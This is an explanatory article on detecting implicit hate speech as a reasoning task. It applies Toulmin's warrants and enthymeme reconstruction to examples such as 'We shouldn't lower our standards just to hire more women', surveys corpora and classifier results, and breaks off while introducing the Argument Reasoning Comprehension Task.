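# Implicit Hate Speech Detection as a Reasoning Task: Reconstructing the Unstated Warrant

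## What implicit hate speech is and why its words are not enough

Hate speech is language that attacks people because of a characteristic such as race, religion, disability or sex. Much of it contains slurs or open insults, and software can find a good share of that by searching for those words. Implicit hate speech demeans a group through what it implies, without slurs or open hostility, so a reader sees the insult only after supplying something the writer left out. For example, "We shouldn't lower our standards just to hire more women" contains no rude words, but it becomes demeaning once the reader adds the belief that seems to lie behind it, that women are less qualified than men.

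Researchers in natural language processing have tried for about a decade to build systems that recognise such messages. A system can label a message correctly for a bad reason. It might flag the sentence about hiring merely because it contains the word "women", in which case it would also flag "We should hire more women". A correct label therefore does not show that the system has worked out what the writer left unsaid.

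### Explicit, implicit and subtle

Definitions of hate speech differ mostly on borderline cases. *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages* (Ocampo, Sviridova et al., 2023) uses Meta's definition of hate speech as a direct attack on people, rather than concepts or institutions, because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics include race, caste, religious affiliation, sex, gender identity and severe disease. The definition covers severe attacks on immigrants but not criticism of immigration policy. This distinction between people and policies makes the sentence about hiring hard to classify.

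Waseem, Davidson and colleagues distinguished explicit from implicit abuse in *Understanding Abuse* (2017). They had noticed that research teams used labels such as "hate speech" and "cyberbullying" inconsistently, so that what one team called hate speech another called merely offensive. They proposed sorting abuse by whether it targets a particular person or a whole group, and by how openly it does so. Explicit abuse is "unambiguous in its potential to be abusive", as when it contains a racial slur. Implicit abuse "does not immediately imply or denote abuse", because the writer uses ambiguous terms or sarcasm, or avoids profanity. One of their examples is a comment praising someone's breathtaking intelligence, which looks friendly until one learns that it was a response to a beauty contestant's poor answer to a question. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) still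 bases its definition of implicit misogyny on the 2017 wording.

*Implicitly Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder, 2021) uses a more mechanical test, counting abuse as implicit when no unambiguously abusive word conveys it. Anyone with a good dictionary of abusive words can apply this test, at least roughly.

Ocampo and colleagues also distinguish implicit messages from subtle ones, which they thought researchers had conflated. To understand an implicit message, the reader has to go beyond its literal meaning, through irony, metaphor, exaggeration or missing background. In a subtle message, the literal meaning still matters most, but the way it is phrased makes it hard to grasp. When a forum user modestly admits his shaky grasp of American law and then slips a slur into an accusation, his message is explicit and subtle. When another user jokes that he sometimes cannot tell North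 Florida from Nigeria, his message is implicit because it contains no hateful word, but it is not subtle because its point is obvious.

Ocampo and colleagues labelled 11,247 hateful messages, of which only 260 were subtle. For each implicit message, they recorded which of 18 devices the writer had used. The most common was inference, which appeared in 59 per cent of these messages, and 49 per cent lacked context that a reader would need.

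Researchers have not settled on categories for implicit hate speech. In *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) sort it by what a reader needs to judge it. "Shallow" messages show their intent on the surface, "targeted" ones allude to a person, place or event that the reader must identify, and "context-dependent" ones stay ambiguous until the reader knows the situation. Calling a woman "brave" for wearing a certain outfit is context-dependent, and the sentence about hiring probably is too.

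### Two meanings of misogyny

Much of the work on unstated meaning concerns women, and the word "misogyny" has two senses in that work. The older sense is hatred of women. The hiring sentence hardly fits that definition, since its writer may feel no ill will toward women.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Muti, 2025), a doctoral thesis on detecting misogyny, uses the term in a newer sense. It defines misogyny as a property of social environments in which men, other women and social structures "keep down" women seen as breaking patriarchal norms, whether through hostile or benevolent reactions. This account draws heavily on the philosopher Kate Manne, who defines sexism as the set of beliefs that justifies male authority and misogyny as the enforcement that punishes women who don't conform. Other scholars treat misogyny as the violent extreme of sexism, and computer scientists seldom distinguish the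 two.

The definition of misogyny determines which messages count. Muti's examples of implicit misogyny include telling a woman that she is not that bad at driving "for being a woman", which is a compliment in form. The remark would not count if misogyny were defined as hatred, but it can count under a definition based on enforcement, because it reminds her what people expect of women drivers. By Manne's distinction, strictly applied, the belief that women are less qualified is sexist, and it serves misogyny when someone uses it to keep women out of jobs. Datasets rarely separate sexism from misogyny this precisely.

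People also disagree about whether misogyny is hate speech. Muti cites a survey of hate speech definitions, from encyclopedia articles to statutes, in which 43 per cent included gender. Opponents of adding gender to hate crime law have argued that women are too large a group to protect this way and that the cases would overwhelm the courts. Muti counts misogyny as hate speech because it rests on prejudice, as other forms of hate speech do.

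### A sentence with no hostile word in it

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) used the hiring sentence, without the word "just", as its leading example. The version with "just" appears in *Thinking Fair and Slow* (2024), a study of ways to reduce bias in the output of language models. The extra word makes the remark slightly worse, because it presents hiring more women as a poor reason for doing anything.

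The writer opposes lowering standards to hire more women, which makes sense only if hiring more women would mean accepting lower standards. If the women who apply were as well qualified as the men, the firm could hire more of them without changing its standards. So the writer appears to hold the belief that Sap and colleagues write out as "women (candidates) are less qualified". A reader who wants to object has to put this belief into words first, because hardly anyone favours lower standards and there is almost nothing else in the sentence to argue with. Argumentation theorists, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, call an unstated link of this kind a warrant.

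A program that checks words against a list can do none of that reasoning. *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2020) tests such a program, which flags every tweet containing at least one of the 861 highest-scoring entries in a dictionary that scores words for offensiveness. There is no reason to put "lower", "standards" or "hire" on a list of profanities and slurs, so a program like this would not flag the hiring sentence. Adding "women" to the list would catch it, but would also flag every harmless sentence containing that word.

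Recall is the share of hateful messages that a classifier, a program that assigns labels, flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are hateful. On a standard test of offensive tweets, the word list reached a recall of 0.56 and a precision of 0.63, while the best system in the competition that produced the test reached 0.75 and 0.76. The list did fairly well for a method that only matches words, and Caselli and colleagues concluded that the test was full of messages that are easy to recognize because they contain a swear word.

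That winning system was a fine-tuned classifier. It began as a language model, a program that has learned to predict words from a very large body of text, and was trained further on labelled examples until it could assign the labels itself. Caselli and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model, to sort tweets into explicitly abusive, implicitly abusive and not abusive. It correctly labelled about half of the explicit tweets and about a tenth of the implicit ones. Fewer than a quarter of the tweets it labelled implicit were implicit. The share of implicit tweets it found also varied so much across five training runs that some runs must have found almost none. The model had only 726 implicit examples to learn from, and the test contained just 72, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the gap between explicit and implicit tweets is too wide for the small samples alone to explain.

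Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024) show the same failure on single posts in *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed*. A BERT model fine-tuned to detect hate speech flagged an openly misogynous message but missed implicit ones, including one based on the assumption that women are less capable than men.

Newer language models can do a task like this without further training, by continuing from a prompt that sets out what to do. The prompt in *Thinking Fair and Slow* gives the hiring sentence and its implication as a worked example, followed by an instruction to write the implication of a new text.

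Commercial services have the same problem. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five widely used moderation services. All five missed too much implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. They also relied on group names, such as "black", as a sign of hate, so they flagged posts that argued against hate speech and posts that used reclaimed slurs.

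### Why people disagree about implicit cases

Suppose a firm proposes dropping its five-year experience requirement to meet a target for women managers. Someone at the meeting replies, "We shouldn't lower our standards just to hire more women." The firm has already proposed lowering a standard, so the speaker needs to believe only that the requirement is worth keeping. A colleague might answer that five years is an arbitrary number, or that women have had fewer chances to gain that experience, and the two would be having an ordinary argument about hiring. On this reading the sentence attacks a policy, and the definition that Ocampo and colleagues use would not cover it.

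The wording alone doesn't show which reading is right. Sap and colleagues themselves call the statement "arguably innocuous". Muti and colleagues accept that readers may take implicit messages for critiques or opinions, and Crescenzi and colleagues describe indirect misogyny as often deniable. A writer who is challenged can always claim to have meant the words literally.

Context can also make a seemingly harmless comment hateful. Muti's thesis describes a comment under a news article about a girl who had been raped at a party. The commenter said they felt no pity, because such stories always come down to drink and drugs. Read alone, the comment would pass as a weary remark about addiction.

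Annotators often face this problem. When three researchers in Caselli's team independently labelled 100 tweets as explicitly abusive, implicitly abusive or not abusive, all three agreed on only 63. One source of disagreement was the blurred line between a negative opinion and implied abuse. For example, one annotator labelled a sarcastic tweet, which suggested that gun control should consist of guarding one's firearms from thieves and children, as implicit abuse, while the other two labelled it not abusive. After discussion, they settled on implicit abuse. The team also adopted a cautious rule that a message counts as not abusive if an annotator needs its context to judge it and cannot find that context. Under that rule, the hiring sentence might well be labelled not abusive if it appeared on its own.

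Asking what the author intended does not settle whether a post is implicit hate speech. Sap and colleagues asked their annotators separately whether a post was offensive and whether its author meant to offend, and pairs of annotators agreed about the author's intention 75 per cent of the time. Muti leaves intention out of the definition because a short post seldom reveals it.

### Why older corpora hold few implicit messages

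Hateful posts are a small fraction of what people write online, so researchers cannot easily find thousands of them by labeling random posts. Ocampo and colleagues report that nearly all available collections began with a keyword search, usually for words with negative associations. A search for insults finds posts that contain insults, so it would miss the hiring sentence.

The resulting imbalance depends on the collection and on who is counting. The figures for the OffensEval tweets cover the training portion.

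| Corpus | Counted by | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit per implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval tweets, all offensive messages | Caselli and colleagues | 2,901 | 1,499 | 1.9 |
| The same tweets, abusive messages only | Caselli and colleagues | 2,023 | 726 | 2.8 |
| Seven corpora pooled | Ocampo and colleagues | 10,009 | 1,238 | 8.1 |
| HatEval, one of the seven | Ocampo and colleagues | 3,107 | 110 | 28.2 |
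| Implicit Hate Corpus, one of the seven | Ocampo and colleagues | 317 | 300 | 1.1 |

The pooled ratio of eight to one calls for caution. Muti, Emmery and colleagues (2025), in *The "r" in "woman" stands for rights*, cite the same seven corpora for an average of three to one, which does not match the printed counts. The last row covers messages that Ocampo and colleagues took from the Implicit Hate Corpus. They took only messages that the corpus's makers had labelled implicit, yet judged about half of them explicit.

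Wiegand and colleagues counted an abusive post as explicit if it contained a word from a dictionary of abusive words. By this measure, between 33 and 77 per cent of the abusive posts in each of eight English datasets were explicit. The figure for the OffensEval tweets was 54 per cent, but Caselli and colleagues got 66 per cent by reading the tweets and checking slang in an online dictionary. The lookup misses any insult that isn't in the dictionary. When Wiegand and colleagues read 2,500 posts that it had classed as implicit, they found that about one in seven were explicit. They could not classify another quarter, some of which were fragments like "Why so" that had presumably accompanied a picture or a link.

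Sampling without keywords does not fix the balance by itself. Large random samples also contain mostly explicit abuse, and in 2021 Wiegand and colleagues did not know whether people write more of it or annotators notice it more easily. Collections with more implicit abuse tend to come from topic searches or particular forums, and sampling this way can make scores misleading. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that published scores fell sharply under more realistic conditions, and fell further on datasets with more implicit abuse.

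An innocent word can appear mostly in abusive posts. In Sap and colleagues' corpus, 67 per cent of the posts that mention women are abusive. A classifier that flagged every post mentioning women would be right about two-thirds of the time there, and it would flag the hiring sentence without any information about what the writer thinks of women's qualifications.

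## How argumentation theory models the missing link

To understand the hiring sentence, a reader adds a belief about women's qualifications. Philosophers have studied such additions since Aristotle but disagree about what they are. Some treat the addition as a premise that the speaker left out. Toulmin and his followers treat it as a rule for inferring one statement from another. Hate speech researchers have borrowed from both groups, sometimes using one group's term for the other's concept.

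### Arguments with a part left out

In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, David Hitchcock traces the idea of a missing premise to Aristotle, who noticed that public speakers skip steps their listeners can fill in. To show that Doreius won a contest with a crown as its prize, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympics, because everybody knows the prize there is a crown. Aristotle called this kind of speaker's argument an enthymeme. He thought enthymemes often lacked a premise, but it was Stoic logicians who defined them that way, and later usage follows them. Walton (2014), in *Arguments with Missing Parts*, applies the word to arguments that an analyst can assess only after finding a missing premise or, in some cases, a missing conclusion.

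Hitchcock's method for finding the missing premise first joins the stated premise and the conclusion into a conditional: "If Doreius has won at the Olympics, then Doreius has won a crowned contest." It then replaces the term that both halves share with a variable: "If x has won at the Olympics, then x has won a crowned contest." This means that everyone who has won at the Olympics has won a crowned contest, which is the premise Aristotle's listeners supplied. Hitchcock calls the result a covering generalisation.

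People normally leave steps out of their arguments. In Hitchcock's samples of real arguments, the conclusion followed strictly from the stated premises in only 6 per cent of those from scholarly books and 7.7 per cent of those made by callers to radio talk shows. So a gap in an argument is not a sign of bad faith. The hiring sentence differs from the Doreius example because many people would dispute its missing belief if it were stated.

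The recipe is harder to apply to the hiring sentence, whose conclusion is missing too. The writer never states what the firm should do about hiring women. Govier (2018), in a chapter that shares Hitchcock's title, observes that people often write like this, making their opposition plain without stating that the thing they oppose is wrong. The natural conclusion here is that the firm should not set out to hire more women. The argument then runs: we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women, so we shouldn't try to hire more women. Both halves contain "hire more women", and putting a variable in its place gives this rule:

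*If we should not lower our standards to do X, we should not try to do X.*

This is false as a general rule. A hospital that should not lower its standards to recruit more surgeons can still try to recruit more surgeons who meet them. The rule makes sense only where X is impossible without lowering standards, so the reader must also assume that hiring more women requires lowering them. The demeaning belief comes in only as an explanation of why anyone would assume that.

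### Toulmin's model

Stephen Toulmin doubted that the labels "premise" and "conclusion" were enough to describe the parts of an argument. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he modeled arguments on court cases, where testimony, statutes and pleas bear on a verdict in different ways. He imagined a speaker who makes an assertion, called the claim, and then has to defend it. When a challenger asks, "What have you got to go on?", the speaker replies with facts, which Toulmin first called data and later called grounds.

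A challenger may accept the facts a speaker offers for a claim and still ask, "How do you get there?" More facts would not help, because the same question would arise about them. The speaker has to give a general rule that permits the step from the facts to the claim, which Toulmin called the warrant. Its full form is "Given data D, one may take it that C."

Toulmin's best-known example, about a man called Harry, has three further parts. A qualifier such as "presumably" shows how strongly the warrant supports the claim. A rebuttal lists the exceptions. The speaker cites backing if the challenger questions the warrant itself. The table compares the Harry example with one way of laying out the hiring sentence.

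| Part | Harry | The hiring sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | We should not try to hire more women |
| Grounds | Harry was born in Bermuda | Hiring more women would lower our standards |
| Warrant | A man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject | If a measure would lower our standards, we should not take it |
| Qualifier | Presumably | Presumably |
| Backing | The British Nationality Acts | Our work got worse when we lowered our standards before |
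| Rebuttal | Unless neither parent is British, or he has changed nationality | Unless the standard has little to do with the job |

Toulmin's model is an imperfect fit. In his account, a speaker states the grounds and leaves the warrant implicit, but the writer of the hiring sentence takes the grounds for granted and leaves the reader to work out the claim.

### Whether the belief about women is a warrant

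In this layout the warrant is a rule about standards that most people would accept, not the belief that women are less qualified. That belief comes in one step earlier, when a challenger asks what shows that hiring more women would lower standards. Toulmin wrote that if a challenger disputes the facts, the speaker must settle them in a preliminary argument before returning to the main one. Women's supposed lack of qualifications would be the grounds of that preliminary argument. A traditional logician would call that belief a missing premise.

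The same belief can also be a warrant in Toulmin's strict sense. Suppose a manager says that a particular candidate won't meet the standard because she is a woman. The grounds are her sex, the claim is that she will fall short, and the rule connecting them is "Given that a candidate is a woman, you may take it that she is less qualified." Toulmin uses a warrant of this form in an argument about a man called Petersen: "A Swede can be taken almost certainly not to be a Roman Catholic." Both rules lead from a person's group to a conclusion about that person. Toulmin's rule is fair if few Swedes are Catholics, which anyone can check against church membership figures, whereas the manager's rule is based only on a stereotype.

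Whether a belief is a premise or a warrant depends on how the speaker uses it. Toulmin pointed out that one English sentence may convey information in one setting and authorise an inference in another. Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, insists that the difference is more than verbal, because a conclusion follows from premises in accordance with a warrant. The warrant is also general, so the rule about Bermuda covers Jane, Sarah and George as well as Harry. Hitchcock criticises textbooks that list warrants as a kind of premise, and he rejects the objection that nobody can tell the two apart in practice. He drew 50 arguments at random from English-language books in a university library and easily separated the warrant from the premises in 49.

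One of Hitchcock's replies to critics weakens the distinction, though. The critics imagine someone who argues that John will miss a party because he stays away whenever Mary attends. The missing piece is that Mary is coming, which is a particular fact and does not look like a rule. Hitchcock answers that one can rewrite it as the rule that you may accept anything that is true if Mary is coming. The two are logically equivalent. But one can rewrite any missing belief this way, including "women are less qualified", which becomes the rule that you may accept anything that is true if women are less qualified. If that is enough to make something a warrant, the strict sense excludes very little.

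Hitchcock also discusses an example from Toulmin's textbook that is closer to everyday sexism. A jealous husband concludes that his wife is having an affair because he saw her walking to the bus stop with a man from her office. His warrant would have to be that a married woman seen doing this is having an affair with the man. Hitchcock calls this warrant a false generalisation about human behaviour. The husband probably never put it into words and might be embarrassed to hear it.

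### Argumentation schemes and a formal definition

Hitchcock's recipe applies to any subject, and for the hiring sentence it produced a rule that nobody would defend. Walton's argumentation schemes give the analyst more guidance. They are common patterns of defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds unless a reason against it emerges. In an argument from moral judgement, for example, an action is wrong, a person did it, and so that person deserves to be condemned. Someone who tweets that an official should go to jail for mandating a useless vaccine has stated the last two parts but left out the first, that mandating it was wrong.

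The hiring sentence fits the argument from consequences, which says that people should not take a course of action because it would have a bad result. Here the action is hiring more women and the bad result is lower standards. An analyst who recognises the pattern can see that the writer left out the statement that hiring more women would lower standards. Walton's schemes also come with critical questions, and the obvious one here is whether the bad result would follow. A speaker who tries to answer it soon has to talk about the women who apply.

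Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, combine these schemes with classical logic to get a definition that annotators can check. Let P be the set of premises that a text states and c its conclusion. The argument is an enthymeme if c does not follow from P, which they write as P ⊬ c. The annotator then adds material until it does follow. Some additions are missing premises about the subject, and these form the set Δ_P. Others are conditionals that spell out the scheme, and these form the set Δ_R. If the text has no stated conclusion, the annotator supplies that as well. Writing c′ for the conclusion, stated or supplied, the reconstruction is complete when

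(P ∪ Δ_P ∪ Δ_R) ⊢ c′

In words, the stated and added premises together entail the conclusion.

One tweet cites Birx, the doctor who coordinated the White House response to Covid, as saying that nobody had proven that the vaccine would prevent infection. The tweeter concludes that this was unproven. The missing premise is that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines. The scheme, argument from position to know, supplies the conditional that if she is in a position to know whether a claim is true and says it is, then it is true. The conclusion follows once both the premise and the conditional are added.

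The hiring sentence comes out like this:

- **Stated premise (p):** We should not lower our standards.
- **Missing premise (m):** Hiring more women would lower our standards.
- **Missing conclusion (c′):** We should not try to hire more women.
- **Conditional from the scheme:** If p and m, then c′.

The first two lines and the conditional entail c′, so the reconstruction is complete, but it contains nothing about anyone's qualifications. To reach the demeaning belief, the annotator must also ask what supports m. One logically acceptable answer is that women candidates are less qualified than men, so hiring more of them would lower standards. Another is that the firm would have to drop its five-year experience rule, which is the innocent reading from the meeting described earlier.

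Pastor and Oostdijk also limit how much an annotator may add. At least two parts of the argument must be explicit in the tweet, and only one may be missing, apart from necessary common-sense premises. An annotator following these rules might well decide that the hiring sentence contains no enthymeme, even if hiring were among the topics covered.

### How far trained readers agree

Five annotators and two validators spent four months applying this definition to 1,482 English tweets about Covid and immigration. At least three annotators judged each tweet independently, wrote out its premises and conclusion, and reconstructed the missing part. They annotated about seven and a half tweets an hour, and most found doing this for more than two hours a day excruciating. By majority vote, 502 tweets contained an enthymeme, with a premise missing from 439 and a conclusion from 63.

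Pastor and Oostdijk measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance. Alpha was 0.516 on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme, and 0.453 when annotators also had to tell missing premises from missing conclusions. These averages are moderate, and agreement varied widely between batches of tweets. On the simpler question, alpha ranged from 0.324 in the worst batch to 0.759 in the best. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute this mostly to which three people annotated each batch, which suggests that some pairs of readers fill gaps in similar ways and others don't.

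Some of the disagreement came from tiredness and error. In an early trial, one trainee's work got worse in streaks towards the end of each set. But careful readers also disagreed. One tweet mocked Covid rules by asking "Choose WHAT?" and calling a leader a good dictator. One annotator thought the missing conclusion was that people had no real choice, while two others didn't think the tweet contained an argument with a missing part.

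Researchers usually settle such disputes by majority vote before training a classifier. Pastor and Oostdijk compared this with training on soft labels, which give each tweet a probability of containing an enthymeme, estimated from all the votes and from how each annotator tends to label. They fine-tuned DeBERTa both ways and tested it on 149 tweets it had not seen. Soft labels raised macro-F1, a score that balances precision and recall and averages over both classes, from 0.647 to 0.676. Recall on tweets with enthymemes rose from 0.608 to 0.706.

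That gain in recall amounts to about five tweets, because only about 51 of the 149 contained an enthymeme. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, soft labels again raised the overall score, from 0.676 to 0.694, but recall on enthymemes fell slightly, from 0.671 to 0.648. The two versions also used different training objectives, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Pastor and Oostdijk call the results preliminary. The experiment gives some reason to keep annotators' disagreements in the data, but only weak evidence that this helps a classifier find more enthymemes.

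### How hate speech research uses "warrant"

Muti and colleagues base their account of implicit misogyny on Toulmin but use his terms more loosely. They pair a message's claim with a set of possible warrants, which they describe as logical statements that support the claim. In one of their examples, the warrant is that women do not understand sport because sport is stereotypically for men. They argue that this generalisation makes the message misogynous and not just a personal attack. This warrant also fits Toulmin's stricter sense, since it leads from the fact that someone is a woman to the claim that she doesn't understand sport.

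In other cases, the senses of "warrant" differ. Muti and colleagues take many of their English examples from datasets whose annotators had already written the stereotype or implied statement behind each post, and the paper counts those statements as warrants. In this usage, "women are less qualified" is the warrant of the hiring sentence, although in the layout above it supports the grounds.

Muti and colleagues also distinguish warrants from implied assumptions, which they describe as generally broader. A warrant connects particular evidence to a claim, while an implied assumption is anything a reader must take the writer to believe for the message to make sense. For the hiring sentence, one such assumption might be that skilled jobs naturally belong to men. They acknowledge that the two look much alike in their prompts for language models, and they test both wordings because models are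 sensitive to phrasing.

Philosophers have not settled on one meaning either. *The Account of Warrants in Bermejo-Luque's Giving Reasons* (Pinto, 2011) contrasts four accounts of warrants, by Toulmin, Hitchcock, Bermejo-Luque and Pinto himself. Hate speech researchers can reasonably use the term loosely, since a moderator needs the demeaning proposition whatever its place in the argument. But the choice of definition affects which of a model's answers count as correct. A system that gave "we should not do things that lower our standards" as the warrant of the hiring sentence would be right by Toulmin's definition, but would miss what is objectionable about the message.

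### Objections to filling the gap

An analyst can fill the gap in any argument, however bad, and make it valid by adding the premise "If the stated premises are true, then the conclusion is true." For the hiring sentence, this premise would be "If we should not lower our standards, then we should not try to hire more women", which gives a moderator no new information.

Govier shows that making a missing premise more general can attribute to the arguer a claim he doesn't hold. Her example is the ecologist Garrett Hardin's proposal to limit births by sterilising a woman after her nth child. Hardin argued that nobody would be shocked if n were 20, so one could reduce n until the population was under control. A bare conditional linking his premise to his conclusion only repeats the argument. A broader premise, that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is permissible in a less extreme but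 socially significant one, gives a critic something to attack, but Hardin may never have believed anything so general.

Pastor and Oostdijk concede that, for this reason, their entailment test is nearly empty on its own. They use it only to check that no step remains hidden, and they rely on the scheme to limit what an annotator may add. Their guidelines also exclude conditionals that merely restate the step, but an annotator can still stop too early, as the reconstruction of the hiring sentence shows.

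Another difficulty is that several reconstructions may fit one argument. Hitchcock's example is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The unstated rule could cover anything no more dangerous than alcohol, anything no more dangerous than some other legal thing, or only marijuana. Hitchcock thinks the argument stands if any of these rules is sound, and that it is a mistake to ask which one is the real assumption.

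Choosing the most defensible warrant suits someone deciding whether to accept an argument, but it does not help a moderator much. The missing warrant in the hiring sentence could be that women are less able, that few women have yet had the training, or that recruiters with a target to meet will cut corners. Only the first clearly demeans women. A moderator who chose the most defensible warrant would clear almost every implicit message, because a harmless warrant is nearly always available. Moderators have to ask which belief readers would supply in that setting, and readers may differ. One test for language models avoids this problem by offering two candidate warrants, only one of which fits. Pastor and Oostdijk prefer to keep every reading their annotators wrote.

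Supplying a belief also risks a straw man, which means attributing a weaker or more extreme view to someone and then attacking it. Pastor and Oostdijk cite a warning from Walton and his co-authors that any attempt to state what an arguer left unsaid carries this danger. The speaker at the meeting who only wants to keep a five-year rule could fairly complain if a colleague replied, "So you think women are incompetent." Govier warns that charity is risky too, because a critic who rebuilds an argument in its strongest form may end up with something the author never meant.

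Hitchcock's view of warrants suggests a way to limit the danger. He holds that an unstated warrant is generally not part of what the author said, so it does not belong in a diagram of the argument. It comes up only when someone asks whether the inference is sound. A moderator could likewise point out that a remark depends on the assumption that women are less qualified, without claiming to know that the writer believes it. This is less of an accusation, though a writer with an innocent reason could still dispute it.

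Refusing to supply any missing premise also has a drawback. Pastor and Oostdijk cite research on Italian campaign slogans which found that voters mostly did not challenge contestable claims when slogans only implied them, but resisted the same claims at once when pilot versions stated them openly. They also cite the linguist Anne Reboul's argument that readers who work out a message for themselves come to see it as their own idea and believe it more readily. If she is right, an unstated belief about women may persuade people who would reject it if it were stated openly, and someone has to state it before anyone can challenge it.

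Finally, a joke or an insult may contain no argument at all. Govier mentions a radical suggestion by Dan Levi, that premises only seem to be missing because analysts insist on setting everything out as premises and a conclusion. Hitchcock came to think that usually no premise is missing, partly because people who reason this way do not feel they have left anything out. Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators found no enthymeme in 980 of the 1,482 tweets, though some of those tweets contained arguments with nothing contentious left out.

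Still, Toulmin's parts can help explain remarks that are not arguments. For example, someone might compliment a woman by saying she is not that bad at driving "for being a woman". The speaker is not trying to prove anything, but the remark treats the driver as an exception to a rule, roughly "Given that the driver is a woman, you may take it that she drives badly." In Toulmin's terms, it supplies a rebuttal to an unstated warrant. Calling a woman "brave" for wearing a certain outfit is harder to analyze this way, because the analyst would have to supply most of the argument.

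### Marking the parts of hateful messages

Annotators can avoid much of this trouble by marking what a message contains without supplying the missing premise. *Why missing premises can be missed* (2020) defends one such framework, the Periodic Table of Arguments, as an alternative to adding premises from a list of schemes. Damián Furman and colleagues adapted it to hateful tweets in 2023. Their annotators marked the justification (the reason offered), the conclusion, the collective (the group under attack), the property attributed to that group, and the pivot, which links the justification to the conclusion. The annotators marked some of these parts reasonably reliably but often disagreed on others, so Furman and colleagues proposed simpler versions of those categories.

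An annotator who marked the hiring sentence this way could mark "women" as the collective but would have no words to mark as the property, because the writer left the property out.

Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Leveraging Argument Structure to Predict Content Hatefulness*, describe Furman's corpus as the first attempt to identify argumentative parts in hateful tweets. They see a weakness in it, since a justification or conclusion in a tweet can be just a hashtag. They worked instead with longer posts from a white supremacist forum, 227 hateful and 136 not, whose premises and conclusions other researchers had already marked. The hateful posts also had labels showing which parts were hateful when read alone. In these posts, 209 of the 406 premises and 58 of the 227 conclusions were not hateful when read alone. In one post, two harmless-looking premises about why gay people want to marry lead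 to a hateful conclusion about adoption.

Ocampo and Ceolin then trained small classifiers to tell hateful posts from the rest. A classifier given only the number of parts in each post reached a macro-F1 of 0.70, probably because the hateful posts had fewer premises, 1.8 on average against 2.7. The count is a spurious cue, a surface feature that predicts the label in a dataset without bearing on the reasoning. Adding the labels for hateful parts raised the score to 0.957.

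That figure is less impressive than it looks because only the hateful posts had these labels. The classifier received zeros for all the others, so any post with a part marked hateful was certain to be hateful. The reported precision, recall and F1 match those of a classifier that raised no false alarms and missed about 15 hateful posts. Those 15 would be posts in which each part looked harmless when read alone.

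## Testing whether machines can pick the right warrant

A classifier can separate hateful forum posts from harmless ones by counting premises, without using the posts' meaning. To find out whether a system has supplied an argument's missing warrant, a researcher therefore has to ask for the warrant. Free answers are hard to mark because several warrants may fit one argument, so *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) uses multiple-choice questions. The system reads a reason and a claim, then picks one of two warrants, only one of which leads to the claim.

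The task, ARCT for short, takes its arguments from readers' comments on New York Times debates and is unrelated to hate speech. It matters here because a language model scored close to humans on it without following the arguments.

### Two warrants for one reason

In one debate, a commenter argued that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws "for defense and instinct". To find the commenter's unstated warrant, Habernal and colleagues first look for an alternative warrant that would lead from the same reason to the opposite claim, that declawing should stay legal. "Most house cats don't face enemies" works fairly well, since a cat without enemies has little need for defence. Reversing it gives "most house cats face enemies", which leads back to the commenter's claim. The reversed warrant also exposes a weak point in the argument, because one can ask whether house cats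 really have enemies.

An ARCT item contains a reason R, a claim C, a warrant W and an alternative warrant AW. R and W together support C, while R and AW support its opposite. The system also sees the title and a short description of the debate. Crowd workers built the items in eight steps between December 2016 and April 2017, for about $6,000.

| Step | What the workers did | The cat argument | Result |
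|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decided which side each comment took | For a ban | 2,884 of 5,000 comments took a side |
| 2 | Marked the passages that gave reasons | The passage about claws | 5,119 passages |
| 3 | Rewrote each reason briefly | "They need to use their claws for defense and instinct" | 4,294 summaries |
| 4 | Decided which claim the reason favoured | A ban | 1,955 reasons that favoured the commenter's claim |
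| 5 | Wrote alternative warrants for the opposite claim | "Most house cats don't face enemies" | 5,342 alternatives |
| 6 | Matched each alternative to its reason, with another reason from the debate as a decoy | The reason about claws | 3,791 alternatives |
| 7 | Changed the alternative as little as possible so that it supported the original claim | "Most house cats face enemies" | 2,447 warrants |
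| 8 | Checked that only one of the two warrants fitted the claim | Only "face enemies" leads to a ban | 1,970 items |

Before step 7, Habernal and colleagues also dropped the 30 per cent of alternatives that workers had rated least logical.

This process doesn't work for some arguments. In the hiring sentence, the reason is that we shouldn't lower our standards, and the warrant would be that hiring more women would lower them. The reversed warrant, that hiring more women would not lower them, removes an objection to hiring women but doesn't give a reason to hire them. Habernal and colleagues noticed that when a reason already contains the arguer's position, attempts to write an alternative warrant produce either nonsense or something more like a rebuttal. ARCT therefore leaves out some of the most loaded arguments, and many hateful messages are probably of that kind.

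The correct warrant in ARCT doesn't have to be true. One commenter argued that marijuana is not a gateway drug, because milk isn't one either even though most people drink it as children. The correct answer is "milk is similar to marijuana", a bad analogy that the argument needs. Similarly, a moderator reading the hiring sentence has to identify the false belief that the remark depends on.

Habernal and colleagues gave 173 people ten questions each, drawn from 100 test items. The average score was 79.8 per cent, and 30 people answered all ten correctly. Those with extensive training in reasoning, logic or argumentation averaged 90.9 per cent. In almost every group, familiarity with the topic made no significant difference, and general level of education made little difference.

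The neural networks of the time did much worse. Habernal and colleagues trained theirs on debates from 2011 to 2015 and tested them on 444 items from 2017, so that the networks were not tested on debates they had seen in training. The best one reached 56 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 for guessing. In the competition that followed, only one system scored above 60 per cent.

### How BERT reached 77 per cent

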